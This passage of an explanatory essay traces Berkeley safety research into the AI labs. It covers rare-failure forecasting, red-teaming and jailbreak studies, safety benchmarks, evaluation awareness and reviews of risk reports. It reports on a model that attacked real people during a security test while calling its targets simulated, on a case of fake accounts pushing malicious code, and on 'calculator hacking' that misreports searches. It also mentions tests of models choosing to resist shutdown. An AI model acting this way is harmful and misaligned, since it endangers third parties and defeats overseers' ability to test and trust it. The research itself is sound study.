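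A search like this can find failures that random testing would miss, but it may find prompts that nobody would ever type. Another of Jones's Berkeley papers, *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023), looked for more general patterns by having a language model describe the failures in words, so that one description covered many inputs. Jones returned to this idea at Anthropic in 2026.

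### Why a small test misses rare failures

Suppose one query in a million makes a model give dangerous instructions. A developer who tests 1,000 representative queries has a 99.9 percent chance of missing the failure (0.999999^1,000 ≈ 0.999), but a deployment of 10 million queries would include about ten that trigger it.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict rare failures from small tests. Of the ten authors, only William Fithian had a Berkeley affiliation, and he is not a known member of Steinhardt's group.

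The researchers needed a measure of risk that is informative even when nothing goes wrong in the test. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query might get a safe answer 9,997 times and a harmful one three times. The *elicitation probability* of a query is the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour in question, here 3/10,000 = 0.0003. If pᵢ is this probability for query i, the risk of a deployment can mean several things:

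- *Worst-query risk* is the highest pᵢ among all the queries.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose pᵢ is above a chosen threshold.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each query once, 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ).

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 86 percent.

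### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A larger deployment is likely to include riskier queries. Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. Testing 10,000 queries can give a rough estimate of Q(10,000), but no direct estimate of Q(10,000,000).

Jones and colleagues first turned each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which is higher for riskier queries. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, they assumed that among the highest scores

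log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

This assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record values. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values of a random quantity follow one of three distributions, and the Gumbel distribution is the one that gives this straight line. The researchers fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extended the line to rarer queries. In terms of the original probabilities, the line means that −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

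Suppose a developer tests 10,000 queries and finds that one in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01 percent, and one in 10,000 has at least 0.1 percent. Then −log₁₀ Q(n) has fallen from 4 to 3, or 0.75 times its earlier value. The forecast applies the same factor to each further tenfold increase in n.

| Number of queries n | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Q(n) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% | Test |
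| 10,000 | 3 | 0.1% | Test |
| 100,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1.69 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 10 million | 1.27 | 5.4% | Forecast |

If the developer had taken only one answer per query, the test would probably have contained no harmful answers. Yet the riskiest of 10 million queries should get a harmful answer about one time in 20.

The forecast depends heavily on a few test queries. If the second measurement had by chance been 0.2 percent instead of 0.1, the same calculation would give about 15 percent for 10 million queries. The real method fits ten points, so each one matters less, but Jones and colleagues acknowledged that their forecasts are sensitive to which queries are in the test.

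### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method on misuse, the researchers had a version of Claude without safety training generate up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and checked the forecasts against up to 90,000 others. For comparison, they also tried fitting a bell curve to all the test scores, whereas the method fits a line to the highest ten.

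A second set of experiments looked at misaligned choices. Claude answered multiple-choice questions, such as whether to resist being shut down, under 100,000 system prompts (developers' standing instructions to a model). The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means being off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
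| Misuse: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

In the first row, 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the average error to be 1.7 orders of magnitude, the rest must have missed by more than three on average. But most of these probabilities were tiny, so the average error was less than 2 percentage points. The share within a factor of ten rose to 86 percent when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The method also tended to overestimate the risk of misuse, with 34 percent of its misuse forecasts too low, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve.

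Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because a model can compute that in a single pass. But a real answer can give the same information in different words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst deployment query would be no worse than the worst test query gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3.

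The results on misaligned choices look better than they are. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports an average error of 0.05 in the probability itself, against 0.12 for the simpler method. Many of those forecasts were easy because the test already contained system prompts that made the model choose badly. On questions where no test prompt had produced a bad choice, the error was 0.14, against 0.18 for the simpler method. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also be a poor guide to what a model does when it can act freely.

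The forecasts were useful in *red-teaming*, in which people or models look for inputs that make a model fail. A red team with a fixed budget could generate many queries with a cheap model or fewer with a better one. The forecasts identified the more productive option 63 percent of the time, while always picking the option that won more often was right 54 percent of the time. When the options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time.

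None of the experiments reached the millions of queries in the worked example. The largest simulated 500,000 by drawing repeatedly from a pool of 100,000. Jones and colleagues expected the line to continue to billions of queries, but checking this directly would be too expensive.

### Cheaper ways to estimate rare events

Estimating the chance of a rare answer by repeated sampling is slow. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling, which Jones and colleagues had suggested. They drew answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then corrected for the alteration. If q(x) is the altered model's probability of giving answer x and p(x) is the original's, the estimate from k answers is

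(1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. An answer that the altered model gives with probability 0.2 and the original with probability 0.0002 counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and it covers any answer that a judge model considers harmful, not just one fixed sentence. But it requires access to the model's weights, and the judge can make mistakes.

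The same study shows that judging a model by a single answer can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it answered 74 percent of the requests harmfully at least once.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event using only a model's answers. The method breaks the event into a chain of more common ones. If one prompt in ten passes a first threshold of severity, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on, four steps reach an event with probability 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. At each step, the method searches near the prompts that passed the last threshold for ones that pass the next. Eshra and colleagues tested it on answers that were far too long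 or repetitive, including answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They warned against reading the results as rates in real use because the prompts are artificial strings of tokens. The estimates varied substantially when they changed how the prompts were generated.

### When deployment queries differ from test queries

Jones and colleagues assumed that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, to isolate the effect of scale. On the first crux, this favours a separate origin over continuity, because the problem remains hard without any distribution shift. But anyone who uses the forecasts has to rely on this assumption about the queries.

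The assumption can fail because of a tiny minority of queries. In the worked example, suppose that one deployment query in 100,000 is of an unusual kind that gets a harmful answer half the time. If the developer draws 10,000 test queries from the same distribution, there is a 90 percent chance that none will be of this kind, but a deployment of 10 million would include about 100. The forecast of 5.4 percent would then be too low by a factor of about nine, and the developer could not tell from the test data. A larger test will not help if the developer's source of test queries never contains this kind.

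In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found such underestimates with real users' prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all 11 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Possible causes are rare kinds of prompt that were missing from the test, and a curve where the method assumes a straight line. A shift between test and deployment was not the cause, because the prompts were split at random.

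In another experiment, models had to keep a password secret. Schwarzer and Niekum created a real shift between test and deployment queries by testing only the mildest attempts to obtain the password, and the forecast's average squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also proved that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different extremes if the deployment is large enough. An ordinary check that test queries resemble real ones is therefore not enough to justify a forecast about the rarest queries.

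To address this, they trained the model on the forecast's error, so that its highest risks would follow the line more closely. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training that changed the model very little cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. They warned that the training might lower a model's risk scores without making it safer, for example if the model revealed a password later in its reply, and they checked for this with measurements not used in training.

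Even rewording a request can change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around any safeguards. For one request, the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19 percent. Forecasts still worked well when the test set was a random 30 percent of the rewordings and the other 70 percent stood in for deployment. This suggests that varied wording is a problem for forecasts mainly when the test set leaves it out.

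Past users' conversations can predict more common failures fairly well. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They estimated how often the new model would misbehave in each of 20 ways, then compared the estimates with how often it did after release.

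Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. To find the cause, they also had GPT-5.4 write replies to messages from its own period of use. This removed the effect of changes in what users asked, but most of the largest errors remained, which suggested that they came from differences between the simulation and the real product. With a perfect simulation, changes in users' conversations would have caused errors of at most about a factor of 2.5.

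Older data made the forecasts moderately less accurate. Forecasts based on WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT traffic. These results cover only failures common enough to count. Williams and colleagues pointed out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Their data also cover only a few months between releases, and a new model with new tools could change what people ask it to do.

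### Searching for categories of query

A developer can forecast a failure without knowing what will trigger it. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026), Jones, the last author, and five other researchers, most of them from Anthropic's fellowship programme, searched for the kinds of ordinary query that make a model break its developer's rules.

They considered fixed test sets too weak to find rare failures, and searches for individual prompts too narrow, because real users are unlikely to send those exact prompts. They cited a 2025 Transluce study, co-written by Steinhardt, as one example of a narrow search. The same criticism applies to Jones's 2023 auditing paper.

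Their solution was to search for *categories*, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." If many queries in a category cause trouble, a new query that fits the description probably will too. The method uses several models:

1. A category generator writes descriptions, and a query generator writes realistic queries that fit them. The researchers trained both on 1.4 million public queries.
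2. The model under test answers the queries.
3. A reward model scores how badly each answer breaks a given rule, such as "The assistant should not be sexist." The category's score is the average over 16 queries.
4. An optional filter gives the lowest score to queries that openly ask for bad behaviour.

They tried two search algorithms. *Category-level reinforcement learning* trains the category generator to write descriptions that get high scores. *Query-category iteration* keeps the five worst query-and-answer pairs found so far, has a language model describe what their queries have in common, then tests new queries that share some of those features, all without training the generators. This second algorithm closely resembles the method in *Mass-Producing Failures*, in which Jones and Steinhardt also had a language model turn individual failures into general descriptions. The resemblance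 is some of the best evidence that someone brought an idea from the group to a lab, although by 2026 language models had made the approach an obvious one to try.

The researchers gave each algorithm 102,400 queries and compared it with random sampling of categories. The table shows the average score of the best category each method found for GPT-4.1 Mini.

| Rule broken | Random sampling | Reinforcement learning | Query-category iteration |
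|---|---|---|---|
| No advocating AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| No encouraging illegal behaviour | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| No religious discrimination | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

The scores have no natural unit and are comparable only within a row. The reward model learned from pairs of answers, and its estimate of the chance that answer A breaks the rule more badly than answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

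where r is the score. A difference of 2 points corresponds to a chance of 88 percent, so gaps of 4 points or more are large. Both algorithms beat random sampling on all four models in this comparison. Reinforcement learning usually found slightly worse behaviour in the end, while query-category iteration got there with fewer queries.

With the filter on, the searches found some surprising failures. When users asked Llama-3.1-8B in Chinese for a long-range timeline of future technology, it often predicted that AI would rule or wipe out humanity. Claude Sonnet 4 responded with sexist stereotypes when asked for funny names for women's courses. Claude Opus 4.1 suggested staging accidents for insurance money when asked for business ideas in the "grey market" for cars, which is unofficial but legal.

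The scores in the table come from searches without the filter, so they may include categories in which users openly ask for bad behaviour. The evidence on innocent queries consists of examples, and the three Claude models appear only in those examples. A high score does not show how many users would send such queries. The generators learned from public datasets, which may differ from a company's own traffic, so distribution shift could affect these results too. The researchers did not test whether training on the discovered categories would fix the failures, leaving that to future work.

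In a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, Rahn and colleagues suspected that the cause was developers training models on separate batches of data, from which the models learn accidental associations between, say, a language or a list format and a way of answering. The Berkeley group studied this problem of spurious cues with ImageNet-A. A request for a numbered list in Chinese may be such a cue for Llama, as a mown lawn is for the mushroom app.

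### Gaps in the coverage of safety training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed a related explanation in *Jailbroken* (2023), a Berkeley paper on why safety training fails. A language model learns its abilities from an enormous range of text, but developers train it to refuse harmful requests using a much smaller and less varied set of examples. The model may therefore be able to handle some kinds of request that its safety training never covered. The researchers called this *mismatched generalization*. Their other explanation was that a model's goals, such as being helpful and being safe, can conflict.

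Suppose the mushroom app learns to name mushrooms from photographs taken in every kind of light, but its developer uses only sunny photographs to teach it to warn about poisonous ones. At dusk, the app might still name a poisonous mushroom correctly but give no warning. A more capable app could recognize mushrooms in even more conditions where it hasn't learned to give warnings. Wei and colleagues therefore argued that making models larger would not solve the problem, and that safety measures need to be as sophisticated as the models they protect.

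This hypothesis fits the continuity view much better than the forecasting paper does. It explains an alignment failure as a difference between the safety training data and the requests a model gets in use. No alumnus had to bring it to Anthropic, since Wei went to OpenAI.

Later results are consistent with the hypothesis but do not rule out other explanations. Llama having little safety training in Chinese could explain the results for the Chinese timeline queries, but so could accidental associations, the explanation Rahn and colleagues give. The effect of rewording is harder to attribute to a lack of coverage, because most of Angell and colleagues' rewordings were plain English questions close to the originals. Neither team measured what the safety training contained. A direct test would be to train copies of one pretrained model on safety data of varying breadth, then compare their failures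 on requests that none of the data covered.

Anthropic has continued to study how far safety training generalizes. In May 2026 it reported that models generalized better from alignment training when they were first trained to understand the document that sets out their intended behaviour. The approach aims to teach models reasons they can apply to new situations, instead of adding examples of every situation.

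### Constitutional Classifiers

Developers can also put separate safeguards around a model. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, described in a 2025 paper that Ruiqi Zhong co-wrote with many others, are models that check an assistant's inputs and outputs. Experts spent more than 3,000 hours trying to defeat a prototype, and none found a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets past the safeguards on most of the forbidden questions.

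This follows the same principle as the Berkeley group's 2019 tests with unforeseen attacks, because the designers did not choose the red team's attacks. It is a tougher test in one respect, since people can adapt to a defence, unlike a fixed set of six attacks. But a failure rate cannot be calculated from hours of failed attempts, and some individual attempts may have succeeded even without a universal method.

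A safeguard that refused every request would pass this test, so a safeguard's refusal rate matters as much as the hours of red-teaming it withstands. The paper reports that an improved version raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. However, the 3,000 hours of red-teaming were on the earlier prototype, and the evidence that the improved version is robust comes mainly from automated tests.

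## Benchmarks as measures of capability and of safety

The Berkeley group's best-known benchmarks, MMLU and MATH, each give a single score for what a model can do. Hendrycks, Burns and Steinhardt co-authored both. One view is that these tests are the group's main legacy at the labs.

### MMLU

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing examination. Each prompt contains up to five solved examples followed by the question. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it gives the highest probability, and its score is the percentage of questions it gets right.

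Guessing earns 25 percent, and in 2020 the three smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better than that. The largest scored 43.9 percent, which is what a student would get by knowing a quarter of the answers and guessing the rest:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.44.

UnifiedQA, a model one-sixteenth the size of GPT-3, scored 48.9 percent on MMLU after fine-tuning on other question sets. Crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5 percent. The researchers estimated expert accuracy at 89.8 percent, using the results of top exam candidates where available and educated guesses elsewhere.

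GPT-3's scores ranged from 69 percent on US foreign policy to 26 percent on college chemistry. In one example, it completed the rule for the order of arithmetic operations but gave 3 as the value of (1 + 1) × 2.

Hendrycks and colleagues built MMLU because models had matched people on two earlier collections of language tasks within about a year of each one's release, and those collections covered little specialized knowledge. Safety was also a reason. They wrote that high performance on law and moral scenarios, where models did badly, would be crucial for aligning future systems with human values.

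MMLU also reflects the group's interest in unfamiliar data. Most benchmarks at the time included a large training set from the same distribution as the test. MMLU provided five worked examples per subject, and models had to rely on what they had learned from internet text in other formats. This gives the continuity view a little support. But MMLU does not compare a model's accuracy before and after a shift in the data, and internet text covers the same subjects, so a high score is better evidence of broad knowledge than of robustness.

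A model could also do well by memorizing the questions. To check for this, the researchers compared GPT-3's accuracy in each subject with how well it predicted the wording of the questions, and found no sign of memorization. That result does not apply to models trained after the questions became public.

### MATH

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from high school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects at five levels of difficulty, and each has a full written solution. A model has to write its answer instead of choosing from a list, so guessing rarely works. A program compares the final answer with the correct one, treating forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. It ignores the working, so a right answer from a faulty argument gets full credit.

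The first models scored between 3.0 and 6.9 percent. Six university students each spent an hour on 20 of the problems, without a calculator. One who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

Larger models did only slightly better. The researchers calculated that, on the existing trend, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40 percent, compared with GPT-3's 1.75 × 10¹¹. They concluded that progress would require new algorithms. They also found that models did worse when they wrote out their steps before answering. Later reasoning models improved largely by working through problems before answering. The researchers were therefore right that bigger versions of the 2021 models would not be enough, though the new methods came quickly.

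The paper's introduction presents MATH as a test of problem-solving ability and does not mention safety. The researchers also released 23 gigabytes of mathematical exercises for training. A 0.1-billion-parameter model trained on them did about as well as one 130 times larger. Because the training set was meant to make models better at mathematics, it is clearer evidence than the test that the group contributed to capabilities.

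### How the labs used the tests

Developers soon began to report MMLU scores for new models. Google's *UL2* (2022) gives 39.2 percent for a 20-billion-parameter model given no worked examples, and 36.9 percent for the best rival model in its comparison. OpenAI reported 86.4 percent for GPT-4 in March 2023. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported 90.8 percent for its R1 model, just above the estimated expert level, and 97.3 percent on a set of 500 problems from MATH.

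Scores this high make it hard to tell leading models apart. On 500 problems, a lead of one percentage point is five problems, which could easily be luck. Researchers have therefore built harder tests, such as *MathNet* (2026), which contains 30,676 Olympiad-level problems from 47 countries. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.4 percent on it, and GPT-5 scored 69.3 percent. Both labs have since released stronger models.

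Answers that a program can check are useful for training as well as testing. DeepSeek rewarded R1 during training for correct final answers in a fixed format, such as inside a box. MATH had marked its answers with boxes in 2021. This does not prove that MATH influenced DeepSeek, because anyone who wants to check answers automatically needs some such convention.

Alexander Wei is the clearest example of an alumnus who went into capability research. In July 2025, he announced that an experimental OpenAI reasoning model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 out of 42 points. Like the contestants, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without the internet or other tools. Three former Olympiad medallists graded its proofs.

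This result is only weak evidence for the benchmark view. MATH's scoring program cannot grade a proof, so the model's main test was different from MATH. Wei's best-known paper with Steinhardt is also about jailbreaks. A Google DeepMind model scored 35 points at the same Olympiad too, which suggests that AI would have reached this standard at about the same time without Wei.

### *Safetywashing*

MMLU and MATH are accepted as measures of capability, but tests meant to measure safety may also measure capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines which ones do. The title refers to presenting capability gains as progress on safety. Hendrycks had the idea for the paper and made the main framing decisions, and Alexander Pan was a co-author, so this criticism of safety benchmarks came partly from people who had built some.

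Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH, in a table B with one row per model. Rescale each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the direction v along which the models differ most. The capability score of model i is (Bv)ᵢ, a weighted sum of its rescaled results. This single number captured 70.8 percent of the variation in the table.
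3. Rank the models by capability score and by their score on a safety benchmark, adjusted so that higher always means safer. Then measure how well the two rankings agree.

For n models without ties, where dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks, the agreement is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)].

If both lists rank five models in the same order except that the top two are swapped, Σ dᵢ² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, or 90 percent. Identical rankings give 100 percent and reversed rankings give −100 percent. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40 percent as low.

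| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Recognizing photographs that fooled earlier models | 97.9 |
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in oversight experiments | 88.8 |
| ETHICS | Everyday moral judgements | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people would prefer | 78.7 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, designed for oversight experiments | 77.7 |
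| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally | 33.2 |
| Calibration error on MMLU | Matching confidence to accuracy | 20.1 |
| Three kinds of jailbreak | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −28.4 to −42.8 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinions | −66.8 |

The figure for ImageNet-A is a correlation with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. It is consistent with the steep gains that Taori and colleagues had found in newer networks. By 2024, the test measured almost the same thing as general accuracy.

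Scores on ETHICS, the dataset of moral judgements from Burns and Hendrycks, also correlate closely with capability, but scores on MACHIAVELLI, whose first author was Pan, do not. Ren and colleagues suggested that ETHICS tests whether a model can identify what people consider right, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how it tends to behave. They warned against relying on this distinction without measuring each new test's correlation with capability. Members of the group created tests that correlate closely with capability and tests that do not, so the benchmark view's claim that the group mainly measured capability is too broad.

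Even a single set of questions can serve both purposes, depending on the score. Accuracy on MMLU measures capability. *Calibration error* compares a model's confidence c with how often it is right at that level of confidence, which can be written acc(c). It had a low correlation with accuracy, but another common measure of confidence, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5 percent. The Brier score combines two quantities:

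Brier score = E[(acc(c) − c)²] + E[acc(c)(1 − acc(c))].

The Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a term that depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose one model is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time, and another is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time. Both have zero calibration error, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, where lower is better. The whole difference comes from accuracy, so someone comparing the two scores could mistake the more accurate model for the better-calibrated one.

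### Safety that improves with capability

A benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still measure safety. A more capable model may really be less likely to repeat medical myths, and its users benefit whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues accept this, but advise that if a safety property improves as models grow, researchers should work on problems that growth will not solve. They add that improvement on one property does not make a model safer overall, because the same model may know more about making weapons. On a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, where a higher score meant less knowledge, the correlations with capability were between −81 and −88 percent.

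A benchmark that tracks capability can still fairly test a safety *method* if researchers compare one model's scores before and after applying the method. Ren and colleagues replied that developers tend to ignore such rules. For example, BBQ, a test of social bias, includes a set of questions meant as a check on ordinary question answering, but Google DeepMind reported scores on this set as a safety result. Similarly, in early research on image corruptions, Hendrycks and Dietterich offered a score that counted only the errors the corruptions added, but later researchers increasingly used scores that followed general accuracy more closely.

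The correlations also depend on which models are in the sample. The 26 chat models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the best open models of early 2024. Across such a wide range, scores on almost any two tests of language ability will correlate. The correlations would probably be lower among frontier models of similar ability, and a developer choosing between two such models might learn something from ETHICS that MMLU does not show.

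Differences in capability rank account for about 68 percent (0.822²) of the variation in ETHICS rank. The remaining 32 percent could be noise or could reflect differences in how models behave, but Ren and colleagues did not test whether it predicts behaviour. On the third crux, whether benchmark gains track safety, their results therefore favour the benchmark view for several tests but do not settle the question.

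They also doubted that goal misgeneralization was a good argument for alignment research. They argued that if such failures persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks do not capture them. That is a fair criticism of MT-Bench, which scores 80 conversations, but the CoinRun experiments show that researchers can design a test that captures such failures.

### Evaluation awareness

All these tests rely on a model behaving in use as it does in a test. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize a test, can undermine this if the model then acts differently. Suppose the mushroom app's developer photographs every test mushroom on a white table, and the app has learned to warn about poisonous ones only when it sees a white table. It would pass every safety test and then fail to warn users in the woods. The white table creates a distribution shift between test and use, even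 if the mushrooms are the same.

A little algebra shows when this matters. Let a be the share of test situations that a model treats as tests, and f the share of real situations that it mistakes for tests. Let r₁ be its rate of misbehaviour when it treats a situation as a test, and r₀ its rate when it does not. If the situations are otherwise alike, then

rate in tests = a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₀,

rate in use = f·r₁ + (1 − f)·r₀,

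and the tests understate the true rate by

(a − f)(r₀ − r₁).

A model might recognize 90 percent of tests and mistake 10 percent of real situations for tests. If it misbehaves 1 percent of the time when it detects a test and 11 percent of the time otherwise, developers will measure a misbehavior rate of 2 percent, but the rate in real use will be 10 percent. The gap disappears if the model cannot tell tests from real use, or if it behaves the same way in both. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls the second property "evaluation invariance".

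Recent Claude models recognize many tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Anthropic's stricter measure counts a transcript only if the model's internal activity connects awareness of a test to a choice it makes. According to cheema, 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts met that standard, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent Claude models.

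These figures are mostly about *a*, and cheema complains that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour. Estimating that effect would require knowing r₀ − r₁. Without that difference, nobody can use the percentages to correct a test result.

Models might even behave worse when they believe they are being tested. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*. The model often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated. Taken at face value, its reasoning suggests that believing it was in a test made its conduct worse. But it also frequently attacked in situations where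 it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The supposed simulation may therefore have been more an excuse for the attacks than their cause. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in this scenario, but that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether the reason was better training or awareness of the test. The results alone cannot settle this, because the measured rate falls if training lowers r₀ or if a model with a low r₁ recognizes more tests.

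Evaluation awareness is one of the better examples for the continuity view, because the problem comes from a difference between test data and data in use. In the group's image experiments, French shopfronts made classifiers less accurate, whereas a model that recognizes a test can be equally competent in both settings and still act differently. In that respect, evaluation awareness is closer to goal misgeneralization. Testing on more realistic data, the usual remedy for a distribution shift, still helps, and OpenAI does this by replaying real ChatGPT conversations. Realistic testing is harder with an agent that might attack a company's network, because the test could do real damage.

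### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In March, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was over the alignment tests, which had missed some minor misbehaviour and which evaluation awareness (the model recognizing that it is being tested) might have weakened. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

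*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, points out that by August Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites the company's alignment tests as one of four reasons to doubt that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The other three concern earlier models and Anthropic's training methods. One limitation the report lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

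Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say it redacted nothing and none of their conclusions changed.

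Their reasoning gives capability tests a role in safety that the benchmark view tends to leave out. If a model cannot carry out a catastrophic plan, its developers can tolerate more uncertainty about its aims. Steinhardt made a similar case for measuring capabilities, comparing it to recording global temperatures. But this reassurance weakens as models improve, and it requires tests hard enough to show where a model's abilities end. According to the same commentary on the August report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research had already saturated, which left the company less sure of its "low" rating for that risk.

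## Automated alignment researchers at Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic tried small versions of the Superalignment team's plan to automate alignment research. It used *automated alignment researchers*, AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments.

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave such agents the problem Burns had studied at OpenAI: how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's labels (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in existing models (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). Both studies use methods and tests from the Berkeley group, but neither has an author known to be a doctoral alumnus of the group.

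### The authors' ties to Berkeley

Jiaxin Wen, a joint first author on the April paper and the second author on the August one, has the closest ties to Steinhardt's group, though it is unclear who advised him at Berkeley. He worked with Steinhardt and Ruiqi Zhong on the 2024 study of how RLHF can mislead evaluators, and his personal page lists a workshop paper with both of them on language model agents that detect human overseers.

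Chen Yueh-Han, first author of the August publication, was in Anthropic's fellowship programme and gives a New York University email address. Chen's tie to Steinhardt is one earlier paper, *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether language models can predict events as well as competitive human forecasters. All four authors, including Chen and Steinhardt, were at Berkeley.

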